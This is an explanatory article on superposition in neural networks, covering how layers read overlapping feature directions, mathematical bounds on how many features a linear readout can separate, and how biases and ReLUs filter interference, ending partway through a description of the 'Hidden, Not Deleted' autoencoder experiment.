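# How neural network layers read overlapping features and filter out interference

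## Superposition, readout directions and interference

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector of numbers, called activations, and computes another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, usually describe these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Networks appear to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, which requires features to share dimensions. As a result, a later layer that reads one feature also picks up traces of others. Dot products are enough to explain why this happens and how severe it is.

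### Features as directions

The usual assumption is that features combine by addition. Feature j has a direction wⱼ, a vector with one entry per dimension, and when the feature is active with value fⱼ the network adds fⱼwⱼ to the activations. With m features in d dimensions the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

and on any one input only k of the values differ from zero. The features themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that gave the subject its present form, argued that this format suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step. It remains a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey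 of the field, point to quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. The word "feature" is also hard to pin down. Elhage and colleagues worked with "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admitted that this was slightly circular.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the vector that holds the features is usually the residual stream. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector that starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer reads from this vector by a linear projection and adds its output back. The stream's coordinate axes have no special role, because rotating the stream along with the weights that read from and write to it would not change the model's behavior. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021)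 describe the stream as a communication channel and expect it to be crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons, each of which takes the dot product of the activations h with its input weights v, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function. In the simplest case, this function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron's output is ReLU(v·h + b). The layer multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. An attention head combines information across positions. It uses dot products to score the current token against the tokens up to that point, and a softmax turns the scores into weights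 that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average linear projections of the streams at those positions, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that represents more than d features must use overlapping directions for some of them. This is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value from the activations, up to a stated fraction of unexplained variance. The second condition excludes layers that mix features together without keeping their values recoverable.

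*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) cites Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, as an example. At its output end, the model uses the 4,096 dimensions of its residual stream to compute scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items, each with its own direction.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) traces the superposition hypothesis to work by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020. Mathematicians in the field of compressed sensing had long studied how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a very small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU at the end. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important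 ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, the older and common observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, though people often confuse the two. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But rotating the feature directions would also produce polysemantic neurons, even without superposition. For example,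 if two features lie on the axes of a two-neuron layer, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value now depends on both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the dot product of h with either one returns the value of its feature exactly.

The post's less artificial example is a layer of ReLU neurons that must multiply x by y. The layer can approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and take the difference. Its neurons then respond to mixtures of x and y, but nothing is in superposition because the problem has only two dimensions. Unlike polysemanticity, which depends on where the axes lie, superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, so it can occur in the residual stream, where the axes have no meaning.

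### What a readout picks up

To estimate feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of h with a readout vector rᵢ. Substituting the sum for h and separating out feature i's own term gives

rᵢ·h = fᵢ (rᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ fⱼ (rᵢ·wⱼ),

where the sum runs over the active features j other than i. The first term is the signal. If one scales rᵢ so that rᵢ·wᵢ = 1, it equals the feature's value. The sum is the interference: every other active feature leaks into the reading, in proportion to its own value and to the overlap between its direction and the readout vector. Inactive features contribute nothing.

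*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of any two of these vectors is −1/2. Reading each colour along its own direction gives the following.

| Active features | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads |
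|---|---|---|---|
| red = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| red = 1, green = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| red = 1, green = 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| all three = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is active, its reading is correct and the errors on the other two features are negative, so a ReLU removes them. When green is also active, interference halves the readings for red and green. If green is weak, its reading falls below zero, so it looks absent even though it is active.

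A readout vector can differ from the feature direction, and Hänni and colleagues define the two separately because the best readout vector need not be the feature direction. In this example, using a different vector does not help much. The vector (1, 1/√3) reads red at full strength and ignores green completely, but its dot product with blue is −1, twice what it was before. The three directions sum to zero, so any vector that reads red with weight 1 picks up weights from green and blue that add to −1, and changing the vector only changes how that total is divided between them. More generally, a perfect readout would need the m-by-m table of dot products rᵢ·wⱼ to have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table has rank m, but vectors in d dimensions produce a table of rank at most d. This rules out a perfect readout when m is greater than d, but it does not settle how close a fixed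 linear readout can come on sparse inputs.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. When all three colours are equally strong, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for no colour at all. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give another collision: a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder can distinguish them. If at most two colours are ever active and none has a negative value, every point corresponds to exactly one combination of values. So in the second row, where the fixed dot product gives 0.5 for both red and green, the activations still determine that both values are 1.

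### Interference in high dimensions

Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are very nearly perpendicular, whereas directions in a plane overlap badly. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) derives this by drawing every coordinate of every direction at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which makes the expected squared length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d². The variances add up to 1/d, so a typical dot product has size 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the three colours.

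There are also many such directions. Edmonds estimates that e^(δ²d/4) random vectors are likely to have all their overlaps below δ. For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.2, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ vectors. Arranging the vectors carefully can reduce the largest overlap, but by a classical bound, it is at least √((m−d)/(d(m−1))) for m unit vectors. This bound approaches 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible.

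Suppose k features are active with values around 1. Each adds about 1/√d to the readout of another feature, and the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum grows as √k rather than k. The interference is therefore about √(k/d), which doesn't depend on the total number of features m. For example, forty active features in 4,096 dimensions give noise of about 0.1 on a signal of 1.

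This is a typical value, and the worst case is much larger. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the error can grow as k times the largest overlap. For 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, Edmonds's bound on the largest overlap is about 0.11, which allows an error of more than 4 when forty features are active. Training fixes the directions, so a combination of features that interferes badly does so every time it occurs. Natural inputs seldom contain such combinations, but *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that an attacker can construct them.

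At least some trained directions overlap about as much as the estimate predicts, even though they are not random. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the vectors that four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters) use to score output tokens. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. The directions of features inside a model are much harder to find than these token vectors, which can be read directly from the weights. I expect the match to be looser for those internal features because related features tend to cluster.

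That clustering also affects the noise estimate, which assumes that features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions. Interference from "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is likely to be present, which helps the reconstruction. The effect was strongest when the bottleneck was tight or when training penalised large weights, and the networks still relied on the ReLU to suppress false positives. Treating all interference as noise is therefore a simplification that works best when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

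Sparsity rules out the dense combinations that collide with sparse ones, as with the salmon and the dark red. It also keeps the noise low, because the noise is about √(k/d) when k features are active in d dimensions. If 128,000 features were all active in 4,096 dimensions, the noise would be about 5.6, enough to hide a signal of 1.

Noise of 0.1 on a single reading is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when a layer needs many readings at once. Most features are absent on any given input, and reading each absent feature gives a small nonzero value instead of zero. Over all m readings, the squared errors add up to about m·k/d, while the squared signal is about k. The errors therefore exceed the signal by a factor of m/d, however sparse the input. For 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that factor is about 31. Elhage and colleagues describe a choice between tolerating the interference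 and filtering it. The next layer can filter it with nonlinear functions, the ReLU in an MLP and the softmax in an attention head, and by averaging over many neurons, but filtering uses up neurons or loses some of the signal.

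## How many features a fixed linear readout can separate

The number of features a layer of d dimensions can hold depends on how accurate the readings have to be. A reading of 0.7 for a present feature and 0.3 for an absent one is good enough for a neuron with a threshold between them, but not for a layer that needs the value itself. The number depends even more on whether the readout has to work for every combination of active features or only nearly all.

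### Three standards for a linear readout

Hänni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a layer can represent features linearly, for features that are either present (1) or absent (0).

- A feature is separable if some readout vector gives a higher reading on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. A hyperplane at right angles to the readout vector then divides the two groups.
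- Features are readable to within ε if each has a readout vector, with a constant bias allowed, whose reading differs from the true value by less than ε on every input.
- Features are readable after a ReLU if the readings are close to the true values once a ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. This standard counts the errors on all m features together and averages them over inputs.

The three colours stored 120 degrees apart in a plane show the difference. Suppose each colour is either present or absent, and at most two are present. The dot product with red's own direction is 1 or 0.5 when red is present, and 0, −0.5 or −1 when it is absent, so a cut-off of 0.25 separates red perfectly. A linear readout is much less accurate at recovering red's value, which is 1 when red is present and 0 when it is absent. The best one multiplies the dot product by 2/3 and adds 1/3, and it is still wrong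 by 1/3 on some inputs, such as when no colour is present. A ReLU applied to the original dot products makes errors only on pairs, so its average error shrinks as pairs become rare.

A feature can be linearly separable even when no linear readout gives its value accurately. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the activations can be any point in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the feature is present when the first coordinate is positive. A vertical line through the centre separates the two cases without error. But the points (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) lie on opposite sides of the line, and their readings differ by only 0.002. Multiplying the readout vector by 500 would widen that gap to 1, but the point (1, 0) would then read 500. Close to the line, any linear readout gives almost the same number whether the feature is present or absent, so it must be wrong by about 0.5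 somewhere, which is no better than always answering 0.5. Hänni and colleagues therefore work with readability to within ε, partly because later layers cannot always combine features that are merely separable.

The ReLU standard is also lenient in that it averages over inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, and each is present independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however small p is. A ReLU readout errs only when both features are present, because they then cancel and no readout can detect them. This leaves a fraction p/(1−p) of each feature's variance unexplained, about 1 percent when p is 0.01. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

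### Feature directions and readout vectors

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the common claim that networks "store features linearly" into two claims. Linear representation is the assumption from the previous section that features combine by addition. Linear accessibility means that one fixed linear map recovers the value of every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1. Accessibility is the stronger condition and needs more dimensions, though researchers have often treated the two as equivalent.

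Accurate readout requires rᵢ·wᵢ to be close to 1 and rᵢ·wⱼ to be close to 0 for every other feature j. It doesn't directly restrict the overlap between two feature directions, wᵢ·wⱼ, or between two readout vectors. Garg and colleagues, who call feature directions representation vectors and readout vectors probe vectors, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions are far from perpendicular. For example, if "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8), the readout vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both values exactly, because each has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's.

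The same freedom exists with many more features than dimensions. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, plus two further vectors a and b that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. They set wᵢ = cᵢ + λa and rᵢ = cᵢ + λb. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors, while a feature's direction and its own readout vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readings work because the large shared parts, a and b, are nearly perpendicular. This arrangement needs long vectors and a wider layer. If all the vectors have length close to 1, the readings can be accurate only if each readout vector lines up with its feature's direction and different features' directions are nearly perpendicular.

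Researchers train sparse autoencoders to decompose a model's activations into features. These networks learn one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. The two often differ, which has led to confusion over which is the "true" direction. On this account, a feature can have two distinct vectors, and neither is more correct than the other.

When features far outnumber dimensions, choosing better readout vectors helps less than the cat example suggests. Shi and colleagues compare readouts by their total squared error when feature values are uncorrelated and the directions are spread as evenly as possible. The best linear readout then has a lower error than the features' own directions by a factor of m/d, which is 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. It does this by multiplying every reading by d/m, or about 0.004. This shrinks signal and interference equally,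 so present features are no easier to tell from absent ones.

### The width needed for every combination

Garg and colleagues prove that d of order k² log m is enough for linear accessibility at a fixed error ε. Their construction requires m unit vectors, one for each feature's direction, whose pairwise overlaps are all below ε/k, and it uses each feature's direction as its readout vector. Since at most k features are active and none has a value above 1, the interference on any reading is below k × ε/k = ε, even if every term has the same sign.

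Random vectors meet this requirement. As the previous section noted, about e^(μ²d/4) of them are likely to have all their overlaps below μ. Garg and colleagues reach the same figure by adding up the chance of failure, at most 2exp(−dμ²/2) for one pair, over about m²/2 pairs. Setting the figure equal to m, with μ = ε/k, gives

d = 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The required width depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm, so for a fixed k, the number of features active at once, the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the width. Increasing k raises the required width much faster. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions and an error of 0.5, the formula guarantees correct readings for only four active features. Extending that guarantee to 100 active features requires 2.2 million dimensions, enough to give every feature its own.

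No choice of feature directions and readout vectors could improve on this by much, because Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Their proof uses the m-by-m table of products rᵢ·wⱼ, whose diagonal entries are within ε of 1 and whose rank is at most d. They show that if d is too small, some row i contains 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the corresponding features, each with value 1, pushes the reading of the absent feature i more than ε away from 0. This contradicts the assumption that the readout works.

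They find that row by combining two older theorems. The mathematician Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. In a simple version, which *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates, a symmetric table whose off-diagonal entries are at most μ in size has rank at least m/(1 + μ²(m−1)). This is the classical bound on overlaps from the previous section, solved for d. For large m it approaches 1/μ², which equals k²/ε² when μ = ε/k, and this is why k appears squared. Alon's stronger version multiplies the bound by a factor of order log m/log(1/μ).

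Alon's theorem, applied to the whole table, guarantees only one large entry, but the proof requires 2k of them in a single row. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every smaller table formed from m/(4k+1) of the features. Each smaller table also has rank at most d, so if d is too small, every such group of features contains at least one pair that interferes by more than ε/k. The features and interfering pairs form a graph, with features as points and a line joining each pair. Since every group of m/(4k+1) points contains at least one line, Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, implies that there are at least 2km lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry, and the table has m rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries.

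The theorem holds only when ε is greater than about 2.2k^1.5/√m, which limits how large k can be. Garg and colleagues regard this as a mild restriction because they have in mind k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features. With a million features and an error of 0.5, the condition allows k up to 36. At k = 100, it would require ε above 2.2, so the theorem does not apply.

For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues show that the required width is of the same order even if the readout only has to separate the two cases on every k-sparse input. They also show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function after the dot product does not change this.

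### The width needed for almost every input

These bounds concern the worst combination of active features. There are, for example, about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyzes a typical case instead. Vompa first fixes the set of active features, then draws the feature directions uniformly at random, independently of one another and of the feature values. Each feature's readout vector is its own direction.

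These are the assumptions behind the earlier noise estimate of √(k/d). Vompa proves that the interference on a reading exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/2k). Adding up this probability over all m readings shows that every reading is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k², because typical interference grows as √k, while worst-case interference grows as k. With a million features, 4,096 dimensions, an error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's bound allows 26 active features, compared with four under the guarantee that holds for every combination.

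Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, using 40,000 trials for each setting. As failures became rare, the measured failure rate approached the rate predicted by treating the interference as normally distributed.

Both results can be true of the same random directions because they fix the directions and the set of active features in different orders. In the setting of Garg and colleagues, the directions are chosen first and must work for every set of active features, whereas in Vompa's, the set is chosen first and the directions may fail with a small probability. A trained network has only one set of directions, but if its inputs activate features regardless of how those features overlap, a small chance of failure over random directions becomes a small share of inputs on which the readout fails.

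Inputs that make the readout fail still exist, and they are not hard to construct. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, activating the roughly seven features that have the largest positive overlap with any absent feature pushes its reading past 0.5. Activating the top 20 pushes it to about 1.4.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer stores a million features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions. On a given input, k features are active, each with value 1, and a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5. The reading of an absent feature is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/4,096). The expected number of false positives is about a million times the probability that such a reading exceeds 0.5.

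| Active features (k) | Noise on one reading | Cut-off, in standard deviations | False positives per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 7.2 | 0.0000004 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3.2 | about 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 2.3 | about 12,000 |

At k = 20 the readout makes a false detection about once in two million inputs. At k = 100 the noise is only slightly more than twice as large, but the absent features that read as present outnumber the active ones by almost seven to one. False detections increase so sharply because the tail of the normal distribution falls off very quickly and each input gives a million chances for a false detection.

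Missed features are a much smaller problem, with an expected 0.07 or so per input. An active feature reads as absent only if interference lowers its reading by more than 0.5. This is about as unlikely as a false positive is for an inactive feature, but there are only 100 active features. Raising the cut-off is therefore worthwhile, though no cut-off brings both kinds of error close to zero. At 0.75, with k still 100, false positives fall from 690 to about 0.8, while missed features rise to about 5.

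Weak features are harder to read because the cut-off must lie above the largest reading of any absent feature and below the smallest reading of any active one. If the weakest active feature has value 0.5 instead of 1, the tolerable error ε halves. The required width in Vompa's formula is proportional to 1/ε², so it quadruples.

### What a trained network may violate

Training does not place directions at random. If related features get similar directions, as in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, their interference terms can share a sign and add up instead of cancelling. Suppose 20 active features from one topic each overlap by 0.1 with an absent feature from the same topic. Together they give it a reading of 2, whereas independent random directions would typically produce an error of about 0.07. The table above would be far too optimistic for that feature, though it might still be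 accurate for features from unrelated topics.

Correlation can also make linear reading easier than either bound suggests. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover all m features exactly if their values vary together so closely that they stay within d dimensions. The interference on each feature is then proportional to that feature's own value, so it strengthens the signal. The lower bound does not rule this out, because it applies only when every k-sparse combination must be readable. Word counts from real text nearly meet the low-dimensional condition. The benefit depends on new inputs having the same correlations as the training data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the network has to read features that seldom occur together.

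Requiring every combination to be readable is unrealistic, since most sets of 20 features drawn from a million never occur together in text. A network that reads its usual inputs correctly and fails on the rest might have only slightly higher training loss. The lower bound is therefore better evidence about what an attacker could exploit than about how many features a model can use. Both analyses also assume that at most k features are active. Vompa allows some additional noise in the activations, while Garg and colleagues assume none. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

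### What a search could recover

A decoder that is not limited to one projection can work with much less width. Compressed sensing searches through all the feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours explanations with few active features. For suitable feature directions, a width d of order k log(m/k) is enough for this search to recover every k-sparse input exactly, including the combinations that a linear readout gets wrong. Directions are suitable if they roughly preserve the length of every combination of up to 2k features, so that no two k-sparse inputs produce the same activations. Random directions very probably meet this condition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a million features with 100 active need about 920 dimensions for such a search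 and about 20,000 for a linear readout, so a width of 4,096 falls between the two. These figures are rough because the paper sets the unknown constants in both bounds to 1 and uses the linear lower bound outside the range where its condition holds. The search also takes many steps for each input and depends on knowing the feature directions. In the paper's tests on artificial data, it recovered features almost perfectly from the true directions, even in new combinations, but did poorly with directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned.

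## How a bias and a ReLU remove small interference

A search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can recover features that a linear readout gets wrong, but it takes many steps for each input. A neuron uses much less computation. It adds a bias b to the reading r·h and passes the result through a ReLU. The ReLU removes any interference that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero. A negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too, but also lowers the readings of features that are present.

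### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example is the pair of features from the previous section, which share one dimension along directions +1 and −1. Each feature is present independently with probability p, and the activation is one number, h = f₁ − f₂. One neuron reads the first feature as ReLU(h), and another reads the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Probability at p = 0.01 | h | First reads | Second reads |
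|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, it gives the other a reading of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. When both are present, they cancel and each reading is wrong by 1, so the expected total squared error is 2p² = 0.0002. Shi and colleagues compare this with storing only the first feature and always answering zero for the second, which has an expected error of p = 0.01, fifty times as much. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

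Without the ReLU, sharing gains almost nothing. The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, which gives 0.51 when only that feature is present and −0.49 when only the other is. The expected squared error over both features is p(1−p) = 0.0099, about the same as when one of them is dropped. These errors are consistent with the shares of variance explained (R²) in the previous section, 0.5 for the linear readout and about 0.99 for the ReLU.

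These figures depend on how often the two features occur together. If they never did, they could share the dimension without error, but if they always did, the activation would be zero on every input and both features would be lost. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on both kinds of features, the networks tended to give mutually exclusive features directions with negative overlap, and to keep features that occur together perpendicular when there was room.

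### What a negative bias costs

In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps, so a layer with many more features than that needs a bias as well as a ReLU. For example, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs overlap by −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove these false readings.

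A bias of −0.31 reduces the neighbours' readings to 0 but also lowers the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening every direction by a factor of 1.2 compensates by increasing all dot products by a factor of 1.45. With a bias of −0.45, the active feature then reads 1 and the other four read 0. Training produced similar adjustments in the networks, with a slight negative bias and longer directions.

The correction is exact only for a feature of value 1. With these settings, a feature of value 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28, and one below 0.31 gives zero. Some combinations of features cause worse errors. If two features that are not neighbours both have value 1, each lowers the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The output then shows only the absent feature between them, with a reading of 0.45.

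### Filtering a million readings

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions and 20 of them active, the interference on one reading is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.07. The table gives the squared error summed over all absent features and over the 20 active ones. Each active feature has value 1, so the total squared signal is 20.

| Readout | Error on absent features | Error on active features |
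|---|---|---|
| linear | 4,900 | 0.1 |
| ReLU, no bias | 2,400 | 0.1 |
| ReLU, bias −0.14 | 28 | 0.5 |
| ReLU, bias −0.21 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU, bias −0.28 | 0.02 | 1.7 |

The ReLU alone only halves the error because it removes only the negative half of the interference. A negative bias of twice the noise level removes about 99 percent of the rest, since few readings are that large. The total error is lowest when the bias is near −0.25, where it is about 1.4, or 7 percent of the squared signal.

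This calculation gives every feature its own neuron. An MLP layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions would have 16,384 neurons, one for every 61 of the million features. A single layer therefore cannot filter every feature separately. It can filter only the ones it uses, or let several features share a neuron.

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) works out the best compromise for the kind of autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced, when it has many features. The features are independent. Each is present with probability p, and when present, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In large trained networks, all outputs behaved almost identically. One network with 512 features and p = 4.5 percent multiplied each feature's own value by about 1.29 and added a bias of about −0.18. Without interference, the network therefore outputs 1.11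 for a feature of value 1, 0.47 for a value of 0.5, and 0 for values below 0.14.

Their analysis separates the error on absent features from the error on present ones. Absent features are so numerous that the bias has to suppress their error first. The required bias is about the noise times √ln(1/p), so it rises only slowly as features become rarer. The remaining error comes mostly from present features, whose values are distorted by the noise and the bias. A network that always output zero would have an error of about p/3 per feature. When k is much smaller than d, the trained networks reduce this to order p·k/d, up to a logarithmic factor.

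Cowsik and colleagues also show that replacing the ReLU with another function applied to each reading separately could improve on this by at most a constant factor. The same holds for rules that keep some readings and discard the rest. A reading is the sum of a feature's value and its interference, and a function that receives only the sum cannot separate them. It can often detect the feature, but its estimate of the value stays noisy.

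### Cancelling interference with a second neuron

A ReLU at the output makes negative interference harmless, so a network can also remove positive interference by making it negative. Elhage and colleagues found an example in a network they trained to output the absolute value of each input. The inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are mostly zero. If inputs don't share neurons, each input x needs two, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were sparse enough, the network used some neurons for several inputs.

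Suppose one neuron handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, it responds equally to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and both outputs are 1 in either case. The trained network instead used unequal weights, such as 2 and −½ on the inputs and ½ and 2 on the outputs.

| Input | Shared neuron | Sent to output 1 | Sent to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
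| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each output still receives the right value from its own input, but the interference is now very uneven. The input x₂ adds only 0.25 to output 1, whereas x₁ adds 4 to output 2, which should be zero when x₂ is absent. The network used another neuron to inhibit output 2 when x₁ is present. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) and has a weight of −4 on output 2 cancels this interference. When x₁ is absent, the neuron outputs zero, and output 2 responds correctly to x₂.

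Errors remain when both inputs are active. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the shared neuron sends 3 to output 2, the inhibiting neuron sends −4, and the neuron for positive values of x₂ sends 1. The total is 0, but the correct answer is 1. The motif also saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron does something else as well, since a neuron used only for inhibition would cancel the saving. Elhage and colleagues could not explain every weight in the network, and believed the rest acted as small, input-dependent biases.

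### A step that is flat on both sides

A ReLU with a negative bias is flat only on the side of absent features. Above the threshold it passes on all the noise in the reading of a present feature. Subtracting a second ReLU flattens the upper side too:

s(x) = 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6).

This function is 0 for readings below 0.4 and 1 for readings above 0.6, and rises steeply in between. It turns a reading of 0.85 or 1.15 for a present feature into exactly 1, and a reading of 0.2 for an absent feature into 0. In the million-feature example, at least one absent feature has a reading above 0.4 on only about one input in 200.

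The step uses two neurons where a threshold uses one, and it works only for features that are either present or absent, because it outputs 1 for both 0.7 and 1. On the ramp, the slope of 5 multiplies any error in the reading by five. A gentler slope would amplify errors less but leave narrower flat regions.

*Rotations in Superposition*, an Alignment Forum post about running many small networks inside a large one, uses such a step to clean an "on-indicator", a signal that a particular small network is in use. According to a reply in the post's comments, each indicator is already spread over several pairs of neurons, which reduces the noise by averaging. Exact zeros and ones are most useful in deep networks, where, as *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes, computing over several layers adds noise that has to stay smaller than the signal.

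### When interference helps

All these methods treat interference as error, but interference between correlated features can help, as it did with "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues. The gain was large for some words, such as "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, that were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When one of these words was the only active feature, the network reconstructed it with an R² near zero, compared with above 0.5 on real passages. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

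Here the bias helps the network combine evidence. Suppose that the word contributes 0.4 to its reading, related words contribute 0.5, and the bias is −0.5. After the ReLU, the reading is zero for the word alone or the related words alone, but 0.4 for both together. Prieto and colleagues observed this pattern: related words gave "Beatles" a positive reading, and the negative bias and ReLU suppressed that reading in similar passages where the word did not occur. But the network misses the word when it appears in an unfamiliar context.

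Some groups of features need no filtering. The directions for the twelve months overlapped, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, because the words vary together in a regular yearly pattern. Across the vocabulary, more words needed filtering than not. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² cut-off of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

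Prieto and colleagues also explain why networks exploit correlations more when the bottleneck is tight or training penalises large weights. Filtering requires each feature direction to have length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about m. A linear solution that exploits correlations needs a total of only d, which is much smaller than m when the layer is narrow.

### Features that stay in the hidden state

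A feature can remain in the activations even when its output is zero. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* with autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. Each feature is present 10 percent of the time, with a value between 0.2 and 1. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, held all feature directions fixed, and trained the readout to reconstruct the input. They then continued training with an added penalty that drove B's output close to zero.

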